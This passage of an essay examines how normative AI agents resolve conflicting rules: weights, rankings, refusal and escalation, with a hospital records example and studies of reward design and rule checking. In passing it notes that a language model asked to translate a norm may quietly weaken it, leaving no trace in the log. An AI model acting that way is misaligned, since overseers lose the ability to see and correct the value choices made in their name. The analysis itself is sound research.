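Merging norms is just as risky. As separate norms, L and Q give a penalty of 4, 2 or 6, depending on whether a call breaks L, Q or both. Someone tidying the rulebook might combine them into one rule on telephoning and keep the heavier weight, which would lower the penalty for breaking both from 6 to 4. Adding the weights would leave tonight's decision unchanged, but it would raise the penalty for a night call on a recorded line from 2 to 6. A single norm that the agent either keeps or breaks has only one penalty, so no weight makes the merger neutral.

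With Q at 1, sending and telephoning both carry a total penalty of 5. A core-guided solver that finds the cores {D, C, L} and {D, C, Q} ends with no uncovered penalty on C, L or Q, and it accepts whichever plan it reaches first. Which plan it reaches first can depend on the order of the variables in a file or on a software update. Engesser and Ciabattoni define the optimal decisions as a set and give no rule for choosing among them.

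People can choose a tie-breaking rule deliberately. Kidney exchange programmes match patients who have incompatible donors with donors from other pairs, and several sets of exchanges may be equally good overall but help different patients. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) proposes a lottery over the optimal solutions, with each patient's chances set by a stated standard of fairness. A hospital might find a lottery between consent and a night call absurd, and choose a rule that refers such ties to a supervisor instead.

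The same sensitivity to wording occurs in belief merging, which combines the contradictory beliefs or goals of several people. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, point out that if a method selects among formulas, replacing someone's list of goals with a single equivalent conjunction can change the result. It does not change the result of methods that measure how far each outcome is from satisfying a person's whole list. *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021) adds that if a method sums over formulas, a source can gain influence by supplying the same formula several times. A hospital department that writes its main concern into five rules gains influence in the same way, even if it only meant to be thorough.

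The hospital could instead apply one penalty for each department whose rules the agent breaks. Suppose the surgeons wrote D, the privacy office wrote C and the family liaison office wrote both L and Q. With a penalty of 1 per department, each of the three plans has a total penalty of 1, however the departments word their rules. But the totals depend on how the hospital is organised. If the liaison office later splits into a daytime team and a night team, with one rule each, the penalty for telephoning rises to 2.

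A ranking is much more robust, and it still selects the telephone call after all three edits. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* gives an example in which wording can still matter. Adapted to the hospital, the higher rule is "contact the daughter by telephone or text message", and the lower one is "do not telephone her and do not text her". If the lower rule is written as a single norm, the agent has to break it to follow the higher one, and sending a text ranks the same as doing both. If it is written as two norms, the agent breaks only one of them.

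### How far ahead, and to how many decimals

The planning horizon, or how far ahead the agent plans, can decide a case even when the ranking is fixed. The agent waits until the six o'clock deadline falls within its horizon, because until then its plans contain no late record and waiting breaks no norm. With a ninety-minute horizon, it starts planning for the deadline at half past four and telephones the daughter. With a forty-minute horizon, it starts at twenty past five, when there is no time left for a call, so it sends the record without consent.

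Engineers often base the planning horizon on computing time, as Adam and Eiter did when they planned a few steps ahead on a grid. In the motion planner of Halder and colleagues, "eventually" means "before the end of the plan". In their main experiments, the planner planned three seconds ahead, so it treated a car that would return to its lane after four seconds the same as one that would never return.

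Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose the committee members score the norms separately and the averages are 8.2 for D, 5.4 for C, 3.6 for L and 1.6 for Q. Telephoning then has a penalty of 5.2 and sending has a penalty of 5.4, so the agent should telephone. But MaxSAT takes whole-number weights, and a programmer who rounds the averages gets 8, 5, 4 and 2. The penalties become 6 for telephoning and 5 for sending, so the agent sends the record without consent. Multiplying the averages by ten instead of rounding them would avoid this, but a programmer who regards the decimals as noise has no reason to do it.

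All of these examples depend on a close result. If C had a weight of 20, none of the edits would make the agent send the record, and if C had a weight of 1, only much larger changes would stop the agent from sending it. The premise that technical details decide the outcome therefore holds only in close cases, which are unfortunately the ones people disagree about most.

### What the committee signed

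Suppose the hospital's ethics committee did sign the table of weights. It may have approved the four numbers, the order in which they rank the norms, or the decisions that follow from them. Whether it approved sending the record depends on which of these it meant to approve, since people can approve a set of numbers without approving everything that follows from it.

Knox and colleagues gave an early demonstration by reviewing 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driverless cars. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score, which its designers define in a reward function. They examined ten of the papers in detail, and nine gave enough information to test whether the reward function scores a car that crashes halfway to its destination above one that stays parked. In seven of the nine, it did.

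They then asked how much risk of a crash each function would accept. Let G be the score for a trip and p the chance of arriving safely. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example in which a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a safe trip is 5/6. The function therefore favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, even though the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for a safe trip.

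A driver could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American does and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine published functions. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

A low collision penalty can have a purpose, so it doesn't show that the researchers approved of crashing. Knox and colleagues note that a car in training may learn never to move if the penalty is too high, and they recommend starting low and raising the penalty as the car improves. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. They had approved only the driving they saw in tests, not what the function's numbers would imply in other situations.

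More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still list duplicate terms and mismatches with human preferences among common pitfalls, though they rely on earlier studies for this. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an agent trained to steer around pillars with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in contact, so passing through a pillar reduced its reward only slightly. Raising the penalty to 5 or 10 increased clearance only partially and unreliably over ten training runs at each setting. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a controller for a skidding car succeeded less often when its designers raised the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2, possibly because it became too cautious to complete the manoeuvre.

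These results apply only partly to solver-guarded planners. A learning program may fail to find the behaviour that its score favours, so a heavier penalty can backfire. An exact solver always finds a plan with the best objective value, so raising the weight of a norm it already keeps will never make it break that norm. The objective value of its current plan stays the same, while that of every plan that breaks the norm gets worse. With either system, it is hard to foresee which trade-offs a set of weights implies.

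Muslimani and colleagues measured that difficulty in a study with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants first watched 12 runs of a small game in which an agent has to find food and water, and saw how an expert ranked those runs. They then saw pairs of reward functions and chose the one that better matched the expert's preferences. Given only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of the participants did no better than guessing. When they could see how closely each function's ranking agreed with the expert's, they chose correctly 93% of the time, or 95% with a chart of the differences.

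The evidence is thin, since the study had only eleven participants and one toy game, and three of them made no mistakes even without help. But the participants were specialists reading short formulas, and a hospital committee would be no better prepared. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The committee may not mean the exact numbers it writes down. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* proposes that people's stated weights mainly reflect the order of their priorities and only partly the strength. If that is true of the hospital's committee, it wrote 8, 5, 4 and 2 to mean "D, then C, then L, then Q". The agent would telephone the daughter under that ranking, but the weights the committee signed make it send the record instead.

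A weight also means little unless the range of outcomes it covers is specified. If D covers anything from a minute's delay to a record that never arrives, it needs a larger weight than if it covers only the first few minutes. Two members who both give "timely delivery" a weight of 8 may have quite different delays in mind. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights for the range, but by less than the theory requires.

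Splitting a norm into parts can distort the weights people assign before a solver adds them up. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives and varied the detail in which each was described. Objectives broken into more detail received significantly more weight. Techniques that derived weights from overall judgments of options reduced the effect somewhat but did not remove it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* reports that the layout of the list also biased how employees of an electric utility weighted environmental against economic effects.

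The research on structural variation found that division can lower a weight as well as raise it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) also object to drawing conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*. A hospital therefore cannot correct for the bias by reducing the weight of every detailed norm by a fixed amount.

A committee can more easily understand what it is approving when it approves a ranking instead of numerical weights. Members can say that consent matters more than the recorded line without inventing a number, and a short ranked list has fewer surprises than a table of sums. But approving a strict ranking also means approving what it implies, such as giving up C to avoid the smallest extra risk to D, and members who agree with the order could find that unacceptable.

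The designers can fairly reply that people often approve a procedure and accept its results, as voters accept an election that their candidate loses. A committee could acknowledge that it cannot foresee every case and authorise the agent to act on these weights. The agent's decision to send the record would then have the committee's authority behind it, even if no member had imagined that night's situation.

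This works only for the procedure that the committee authorised. If its members understood that the agent would add the penalties, their authorisation covers the original decision to send. It does not cover an engineer's later choice to split C into two clauses, just as an election does not authorise a clerk to count one district twice. It is also doubtful that it covers the forty-minute horizon or the solver's way of breaking ties, because nobody told the committee that these mattered. Some outcomes will also make people withdraw their approval, as when the drone ship's well-tuned weights made it abandon a sailor it had already spotted.

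### What a log leaves out

Designers can most easily answer the charge that relaxation goes unreported. Engesser and Ciabattoni's translation already marks each norm that a decision breaks, so a program can list those norms after every run, with their weights and the cost of the next-best plan. For the records office, the entry would read "C broken, penalty 5; next best: telephone, 6". If a system relaxes norms without keeping such a list, that is a defect a programmer could fix in an afternoon.

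A complete list of breaches can still omit the value choice. After the merger of L and Q, the log would correctly show that the agent broke the telephoning rule, with a penalty of 4, and that sending would have carried a penalty of 5. A reader would need the previous version of the norms to notice that the merger had reversed the decision. Similarly, the agent with the forty-minute horizon would correctly report at twenty past five that no plan with a telephone call was available.

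The log records the least when someone has resolved the conflict by rewriting a norm. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, the car's duty to make way has been rewritten so that the car can stay in its lane without penalty. There is no breach to log, although the ambulance is still stuck behind the car. The same happens when a language model weakens a norm it was only supposed to translate.

A list of breaches also omits the reasons for them. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that detecting a violation is not enough, because the right response depends on why the agent committed it. In their example, one driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner, while another speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency, and only the emergency justifies breaking the limit. The paper proposes that institutions waive sanctions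 for justified exceptions and punish plain disobedience. An institution would also sanction an agent that openly breaks a norm in protest against it, but would log the protest as a sign that the norm may need reform.

Slavkovik and colleagues have designed this scheme but not built it. The design does show that an entry like "5 is less than 6" lacks a justification. The entry explains how the agent reached its decision, but doesn't justify it to a patient who asks why the agent overrode privacy. Only the people who chose the weights can supply that justification, if they had one.

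### Human judgement and refusal as alternatives

It is fairer to compare automatic relaxation with a tired clerk working late than with the thoughtful person weighing each case whom critics often have in mind. The clerk may never write down the reasons for a decision, so a patients' group could not challenge them as it could a published weight.

The way the options are divided up can influence the clerk too. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an online experiment that displayed gambles as tables of possible events. Splitting one event into two raised, by about 19.5 percentage points, the share of people who chose the gamble that did better in that event. A clerk who reads two lines about consent and one about the operation may likewise lean towards consent only because it has more lines, as the solver did.

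That defence has limits. An agent repeats the same mistake every night in every hospital that installs it, whereas two clerks will make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch one of them. A person can notice an absurd result and stop. Publishing a table also does not mean that people have approved it. They can object to its consequences only if they can work them out, and most of the specialists in Muslimani and colleagues' study could not do so reliably.

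Designers can add that the alternatives favour some values too. Refusal gives up D, and escalation needs a default that gives up some norm when nobody answers. Slavkovik and colleagues make the related point that an institution can violate people's basic rights and make society less safe when it turns its norms into constraints that people cannot break.

So the charge cannot be a reason to prefer refusal in every case. But a refusal rule is easier for people to understand before they approve it than a table of weights. "If the rules conflict, the agent does nothing, even if a patient suffers" is one sentence, and a committee can debate it in an afternoon. A table of 30 weights implies more than a billion combinations of breaches, each with its own total. Refusal may be the worse policy for the records office, but it lets the hospital know much more exactly what it has agreed to.

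### Values without a common scale

A deeper objection is that no weight for consent could be correct, because privacy and safety share no common scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. On this view, the committee has trouble choosing between 5 and 7 because there is no fact to discover, so more information or time would not help.

The usual argument for incommensurability starts from a small improvement. Suppose the committee can't say whether sending the record without consent is better or worse than waiting. If the two were exactly equal, slightly improving one should settle the matter, for example by leaving an irrelevant page out of the file. But the committee is likely to remain just as torn. In that case, the original options were not equal, and neither was better. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability.

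Totals cannot reproduce this, because two sums are either equal or unequal, and the slightest change to one of two equal sums breaks the tie. Lowering Q to 1 made sending and telephoning tie at 5, and lowering it to 0.99 would rank telephoning first. A solver will therefore rank one plan above the other even where a reflective person might have no preference.

Institutions routinely put unlike things on one scale because they have to make decisions. Knox and colleagues consider using money as a common unit for driving outcomes. It fits badly even for breaking the law, since the penalties include fines, lost time and perhaps imprisonment, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. However, the US Department of Transportation does put a monetary value on the risk of death. In 2020 it used $11.6 million per statistical life, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks.

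This shows that an agency can adopt an exchange rate and apply it consistently, which is very useful, but not that the agency discovered the rate. The more the rate is a decision rather than a discovery, the more it matters who decided it. Weights are therefore still useful when values are incommensurable, but engineers can't justify skipping approval by saying they merely measured what consent is worth.

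A ranking escapes part of the objection because it needs no common unit. Bench-Capon and Modgil favour ordering values partly for this reason, since they doubt that calculation can usually resolve real moral dilemmas. But a complete ranking still compares every pair of norms. If there is no answer to whether privacy or safety matters more, ranking safety first is no more accurate than weighting them 8 to 5. It is also a stronger claim, because it implies that no gain in privacy could make up for the slightest loss of safety. Only a partial ranking can leave the two uncompared, and then a person, a lottery or a default has to pick the plan.

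Work on moral dilemmas raises a separate worry about what remains after the choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed that a duty which loses to another does not vanish, and that a decent person who had to break it would feel regret and try to make amends. Minimising the total penalty leaves this out, because the agent has no further obligation once it has incurred the 5 points for sending the record. A duty to tell the patient afterwards restores part of what is missing, although the solver can break that duty too, for a further penalty.

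Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules are consistent if there are circumstances in which people could obey all of them, so a night when they conflict doesn't prove the rules are flawed. She thought people should arrange their affairs to make such conflicts rare. The records office could keep its recorded line open around the clock, or ask patients for consent before they need surgery. A solver that weights or ranks norms would not propose either change, because it takes the situation as given.

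### Which designs the charge fits

Every design has to favour some values when the norms conflict, so the designs differ on the other three premises.

| Design | Technical details that can decide the outcome | What people can have approved | What a log of breaches omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Clauses, mergers, rounding, horizon, ties | The numbers, but rarely all the outcomes | Why the weights are what they are |
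| Ranking | Horizon, width of rounding steps, bundled rules | The order, and its consequences if the list is short | Conflicts settled inside a norm |
| Language model judging in context | Choice of model, wording of the prompt | Limits on what it may change | Any norm that it has quietly rewritten |
| Refusal | Horizon, whether one conflict blocks other tasks | The whole policy | Duties that the agent missed by stopping |
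| Escalation | Which options the message lists, and when it arrives | Each decision, if the supervisor sees every option | Options that nobody offered |

Weights are most open to the objection that nobody approved the value choices, particularly when there are many norms and the margins are narrow. A committee that has seen four norms and three plans, with each plan's total, can fully approve the result, but nobody can do that for 30 norms by reading the table.

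When a language model chooses what to relax, it is harder to say whether anyone approved the choice. The model may judge the case better than any table, but the people responsible can hardly have approved a judgement that changes when they replace the model. A model that only looks for a plan that works also tends to give up the wrong thing, as the small models with solver-style repair did in *AWARE-US*.

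Automatic relaxation clearly makes a value choice nobody approved when someone changes the encoding after the committee has signed off. For example, if an engineer splits the consent rule, the agent starts waking relatives that night. The log is accurate, the weights are still the ones the committee approved, and the engineer believes that only the formatting has changed.

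## Whether the choices can be approved before the agent runs

The hospital could have caught the engineer's edit before the agent woke anyone. If the committee had seen the records office case and saved it with the plan it chose, a program could have rerun the case after every change to the norms and warned somebody if the agent no longer chose that plan. This works only for cases that have already been found, and researchers disagree about how many cases people can find before the agent runs.

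*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) calls for people to settle conflicts at design time. Its process has five stages, from listing what the agent can do to verifying that it follows its rules, and developers do not deploy the agent if any stage fails. But Jones and colleagues expect open settings to keep producing new conflicts, and Olson and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to state every exception to a norm in advance.

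### Searching for conflicts in advance

Calinescu and colleagues work with SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has the form "when this happens, respond within this time", and "unless" introduces exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls these exceptions hedge clauses and explains that they prioritize or limit a principle depending on the context.

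Two rules for a home-care robot show how a conflict can hide. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later. The robot has to call by minute three but may not call until after minute four. The same thing happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. (Calinescu and colleagues say three minutes, but the times in their rules give two.)

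Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain how a solver finds a history in which the agent has broken no rule so far but every possible continuation breaks one. Checking every continuation directly would be hard, but each SLEEC deadline covers an unbroken stretch of time, so the solver can instead look for a reachable moment when bans cover all the time left to perform some duty. If it finds one, it prints the events as a timeline, with the rules and clauses responsible.

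The agent can avoid some of these conflicts by acting early. In one example, a robot that has called for support must open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes after the call, another rule bans it from opening them for the next 30. The robot could have complied by opening them in the first ten minutes. Similarly, a timeline for the records office might prompt the hospital to ask relatives for consent before the recorded line closes.

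Every conflict this method reports is real, but it misses those in which no single response runs out of time in this way. A report that lists no conflicts therefore does not prove that the rules never conflict. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a tool that compares rules two at a time, which would miss the conflict in the records office. The agent can satisfy D and C by telephoning, D together with L and Q by sending now, and C together with L and Q by waiting. Every pair of norms is therefore compatible, and a tool would find the conflict only by considering three at once.

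Both tools search only the situations that the designer's vocabulary can describe, so they miss any conflict that depends on an unrecorded fact, such as the patient's wish to keep the illness from the daughter. Jones and colleagues are right about these conflicts, but a solver can find conflicts among facts already in the model much more easily than a committee can.

### Nine sets of rules and twenty conflicts

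Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine systems with 233 rules in total. The table shows how many conflicts the checker found that arise only in particular situations.

| System | Rules | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 39 | 3 |
| Forest-protection agent | 15 | 3 |
| Driverless car giving way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 |
| Patient monitoring | 29 | 0 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 |
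| Factory robot | 20 | 0 |
| Hospital triage | 26 | 1 |
| Checker for data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 |
| Driver-attention monitor | 28 | 8 |

The rules came from an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, working in small teams. The teams had already reviewed their rules by hand, which probably explains why the checker found no rule that conflicts every time it applies. The 20 conflicts that remained were harder to spot because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts about the environment that a system could measure. The checker took less than a minute per system.

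The people who wrote the rules also decided how to repair them, in a session with the researchers who built the checker. Across all the faults the checker found, including gaps and redundant rules, 60% of the changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% were deletions and 7% were mergers. The rule writers still wanted a method for resolving issues and suggestions for possible repairs. They were also co-authors of the paper, and Feng and colleagues list no patients or other users among the rule writers. The study therefore shows that specialists can repair such rules, but not that the people affected would accept the repairs.

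Repairing a conflict can itself involve a value choice. For the home-care robot, Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one, which always leaves time to report a fire. But the shorter ban applies to every fall, so the robot has to respect a user's refusal for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove the conflict, and it would keep the four-minute ban in all other cases. The checker would pass either version. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy. Labeling each proposed repair with its trade-off in this way would help reviewers notice that the shorter ban weakens the user's refusal.

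Reviewers also need a report they can read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a language-model tool for this, because people without technical training find an existing checker's output hard to interpret. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, shorten the report instead. For the home-care robot, the old report gave 15 measured values at each moment, and the new one gives only the three that matter to the conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved conflicts faster with the new version. The test was very small, and each person used the two versions on different systems, which may explain some of the difference.

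### What to write down

Once people have seen a conflict and chosen a plan, the hospital needs a record of how far the approval extends. For the records office, it might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | D and C with L or Q, when the patient is unconscious and the recorded line is closed |
| Options shown | Send now; telephone first; wait |
| Choice and reason | Telephone first, because the daughter can give consent |
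| Limits | At least an hour remains; the patient has not asked the hospital to keep the illness from her |
| Outside the limits | Ask the supervisor |
| Approved by | The ethics committee, for this version of the norms |

The limits keep the approval from being applied to cases that the committee never considered. If only 40 minutes remain, the agent has to ask for a new decision, even though the same norms conflict. But the agent can check a limit only if it has the relevant fact. If the patient told a nurse about the secret and the nurse didn't write it down, the case will appear to fall within the approval. The last entry lets a program find every approval that an edit might affect.

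A hospital can also mark norms that the agent may never relax. If it marks C, the agent can still telephone or wait. If the hospital also marks D, the agent can only telephone, and marking L too leaves no plan. A solver should therefore check the marked norms on their own before deployment.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users decide how strict each rule is. A language model drafts a plan and extracts the rules from the user's request. The user confirms each rule and sets its strictness on a slider, up to 100%. A model checker, a program that examines every state of the plan, then rejects any plan that breaks a rule set to 100%. If the plan breaks only softer rules, the system accepts it and notifies the user.

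Lee and colleagues asked 12 people to try the full system and three reduced versions on tasks such as planning a week or escorting quarrelling relatives to a counselling room. The participants rated the full system significantly more useful than the version without sliders, but their ratings of satisfaction, ease of use and perceived performance did not differ significantly. They also valued the chance to confirm the rules. In the version without that step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they could not correct it.

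The slider settings would make a poor record of approval. Four participants did not know what a given percentage did. The system checks only a sample of the rules, and a softer rule is less likely to be in it. A rule set at 50% may therefore go unchecked, and the user then gets no warning if the plan breaks it. Six participants also raised the strictness of rules that the language model kept missing, to improve performance. A setting of 100% might therefore reflect either a moral limit or frustration with the planner. An auditor would learn more from two labels with fixed meanings, such as "never relax" and "relax only in the listed cases".

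### Rankings tested on a crowd

A committee can also choose between concrete outcomes without using numbers. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of this kind among the driving studies here. People watched pairs of videos of a simulated car crossing the same scene in two ways and judged which was more reasonable. The study collected 40,560 judgements from 65 people on 1,682 pairs across 92 scenarios. Experts who had not seen the data wrote a rulebook that partially ranks 14 driving rules, and the researchers compared the preferences it implied with the crowd's.

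In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) later tested another rulebook on the same data. They collected 19 rules and grouped them, so that a user ranks the groups instead of every pair of rules.

| Source of the preference | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook, on the pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined), trained on the data | 82.3% |
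| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook, with the groups re-ranked for each scenario | 86.0% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The experts' rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs. On the rest, it matched the crowd's judgement almost as often as a typical participant did, which is impressive for a list written without the data. The 86.0% is the best score that any order of the groups can reach on judgements already collected, so it is less impressive than it looks, but it does show that people's priorities vary with the scene. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, most people wanted it to hold its course, while the standard ranking placed swerving to keep its distance higher.

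Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, but those differences can't explain all of it. Helou and colleagues found 763 pairs for which at least nine in ten participants preferred the same video. The experts' rulebook, with a decision tree for pairs it could not rank, still gave the wrong answer for about 13% of these 763 pairs.

In the first video of one pair, the car passes far too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the second it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook places keeping to the correct side above keeping a safe distance, so it ranks the first video as better. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the second. This is the familiar weakness of strict rankings, in which even a slight violation of a higher rule outweighs a serious violation of a lower one.

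A higher score does not guarantee better priorities, though. In another pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked it as better. The random forest matched people's preferences more often overall, but here it ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

The reasons behind a ranking can also change with little effect on how often it agrees with people. Chang and colleagues changed how their rulebook decides whether another vehicle is in front of the car or to one side. Agreement with the crowd rose from 80.97% to 81.63%, and only 23 preferences changed, but a different rule now settled the comparison in 251 cases. Someone who had approved the ranking because of its reasons would have to review it again.

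Agreement with a crowd doesn't amount to approval, because the participants were asked which video looked more reasonable, not whether they would authorise a car to drive that way. They also needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, which excluded pedestrians and cyclists who do not drive. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 people and seven scenarios, and presents it as a benchmark, not a representative study. Its participants saw the same simplified overhead view that the ranking system used. That makes the comparison fair, but people who see only the encoded facts cannot point out that an important fact is missing.

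Such tests are most useful for finding rankings to reject. A committee has good reason to reconsider a ranking that the crowd unanimously rejects, even if the crowd has no authority over the committee.

### New norms and competing authorities

People can also approve a procedure for norms that do not exist yet. Olson and colleagues give an agent one for handling a person's changing wishes about her medical records. If she first forbids sharing them and later allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she first asks the agent to tell her children about her health and later says "Do not share my medical records", the ban cancels the earlier request. If she had said these two things in the opposite order, the agent could have told the children.

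When a ban and a permission overlap only in part, the ban wins in either order. For example, a woman might allow the agent to discuss her medicines with relatives but forbid it to discuss anything with her brother. The agent is then forbidden to tell him about her medicines. The designer also has to choose a default for acts she hasn't mentioned. Olson and colleagues think it more reasonable to forbid sensitive acts, such as sharing certain personal information, and to allow simple ones, such as walking.

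The proofs show that the procedure never concludes that an act is both allowed and forbidden, but not that its conclusion matches what the user intended. A mother who says "Do not share my medical records" after an argument with her employer may not mean to stop the agent from sharing them with her children. The agent could ask her whenever a new statement would cancel an older one. In the hospital, a new norm should also suspend any approval it could affect until the checker has run again.

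Agreeing on a procedure is harder when several people have authority over the same agent. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, treats norms as arguments that attack each other when they conflict. The method draws a dot for each norm and a line between any two that conflict, then colours the dots so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. It compares the colours to find the most important compatible set, where importance can depend on who issued a norm, how recent it is or how specific it is. Joyce proves that the result is always coherent in the sense used in argumentation theory. A refined version lets one norm override part of another without removing it.

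These standards can favour different people. Suppose the hospital's board banned phone calls at night years ago, and the surgical ward recently told its staff to phone relatives before emergency operations. The board's rule applies if authority counts most, and the ward's applies if recency or specificity does. People who disagree about the norms therefore have to agree on the standard, and they can usually see which one favours them.

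Like the tool that compares rules in pairs, the graph also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more norms. In the records office, no two of the four norms conflict, so the graph has no lines and every norm can have the same colour. The method would keep all four, although no plan satisfies them all. The designer would need another way to represent such conflicts, because an ordinary line joins only two dots.

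### How fast the possible conflicts multiply

A set of n norms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more that might conflict. The table gives these numbers for the records office, the smallest and largest rule sets that Feng and colleagues checked, and the 200 traffic rules that Censi and colleagues expect a driverless car to need.

| Norms | Pairs | Triples | All groups of two or more |
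|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 15 | 105 | 455 | 32,752 |
| 39 | 741 | 9,139 | About 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The number of possible rankings grows even faster. Helou and colleagues point out that for each pair of rules, either one can rank higher or the two can be left unranked relative to each other, so n rules allow up to 3 to the power n(n − 1)/2 rulebooks. For their 14 rules, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³, although many of those combinations are self-contradictory. Chang and colleagues count more than 10³⁵ possible orders for 19 rules. Their seven groups can be put in a complete order in only 5,040 ways, but whoever assigns the rules to groups has already made many of the choices.

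Most groups of norms never conflict, so the actual work is much smaller than these totals. The nine systems of Feng and colleagues contain 3,106 pairs of rules, and the checker found 20 conflicts. If conflicts grew in proportion to pairs, a set of 200 rules would have about 130, which a committee could review in about 32 hours at 15 minutes each. But the rate varies widely. At the forest-protection agent's rate of three conflicts per 105 pairs, the checker would find about 570 and still miss some.

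Repairs create more to check, because most of the changes that Feng and colleagues recorded added a rule. Adding one rule to a set of 39 creates 39 new pairs and 741 new triples, so the team has to rerun the checker and the approved cases after each round of repairs.

Each approval also covers far more situations than anyone has examined. Kolyakov and colleagues report an average of 25 measured facts per case study. If each fact had only two possible values, a conflict that depended on three of them could arise in any of the 2²², or about four million, combinations of the other 22. A committee that approves one plan for that conflict approves it for all four million combinations, even though it might have chosen a different plan for some of them.

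Nobody can approve every outcome in advance unless the set of norms and facts is very small. A committee can approve a plan for each conflict that the checker finds, set limits on that approval, and send everything else to a person. The hospital can then count how often the agent refers a conflict to a person. If most real conflicts fall outside the approved cases, the committee has settled little in advance, even if it approved many cases.
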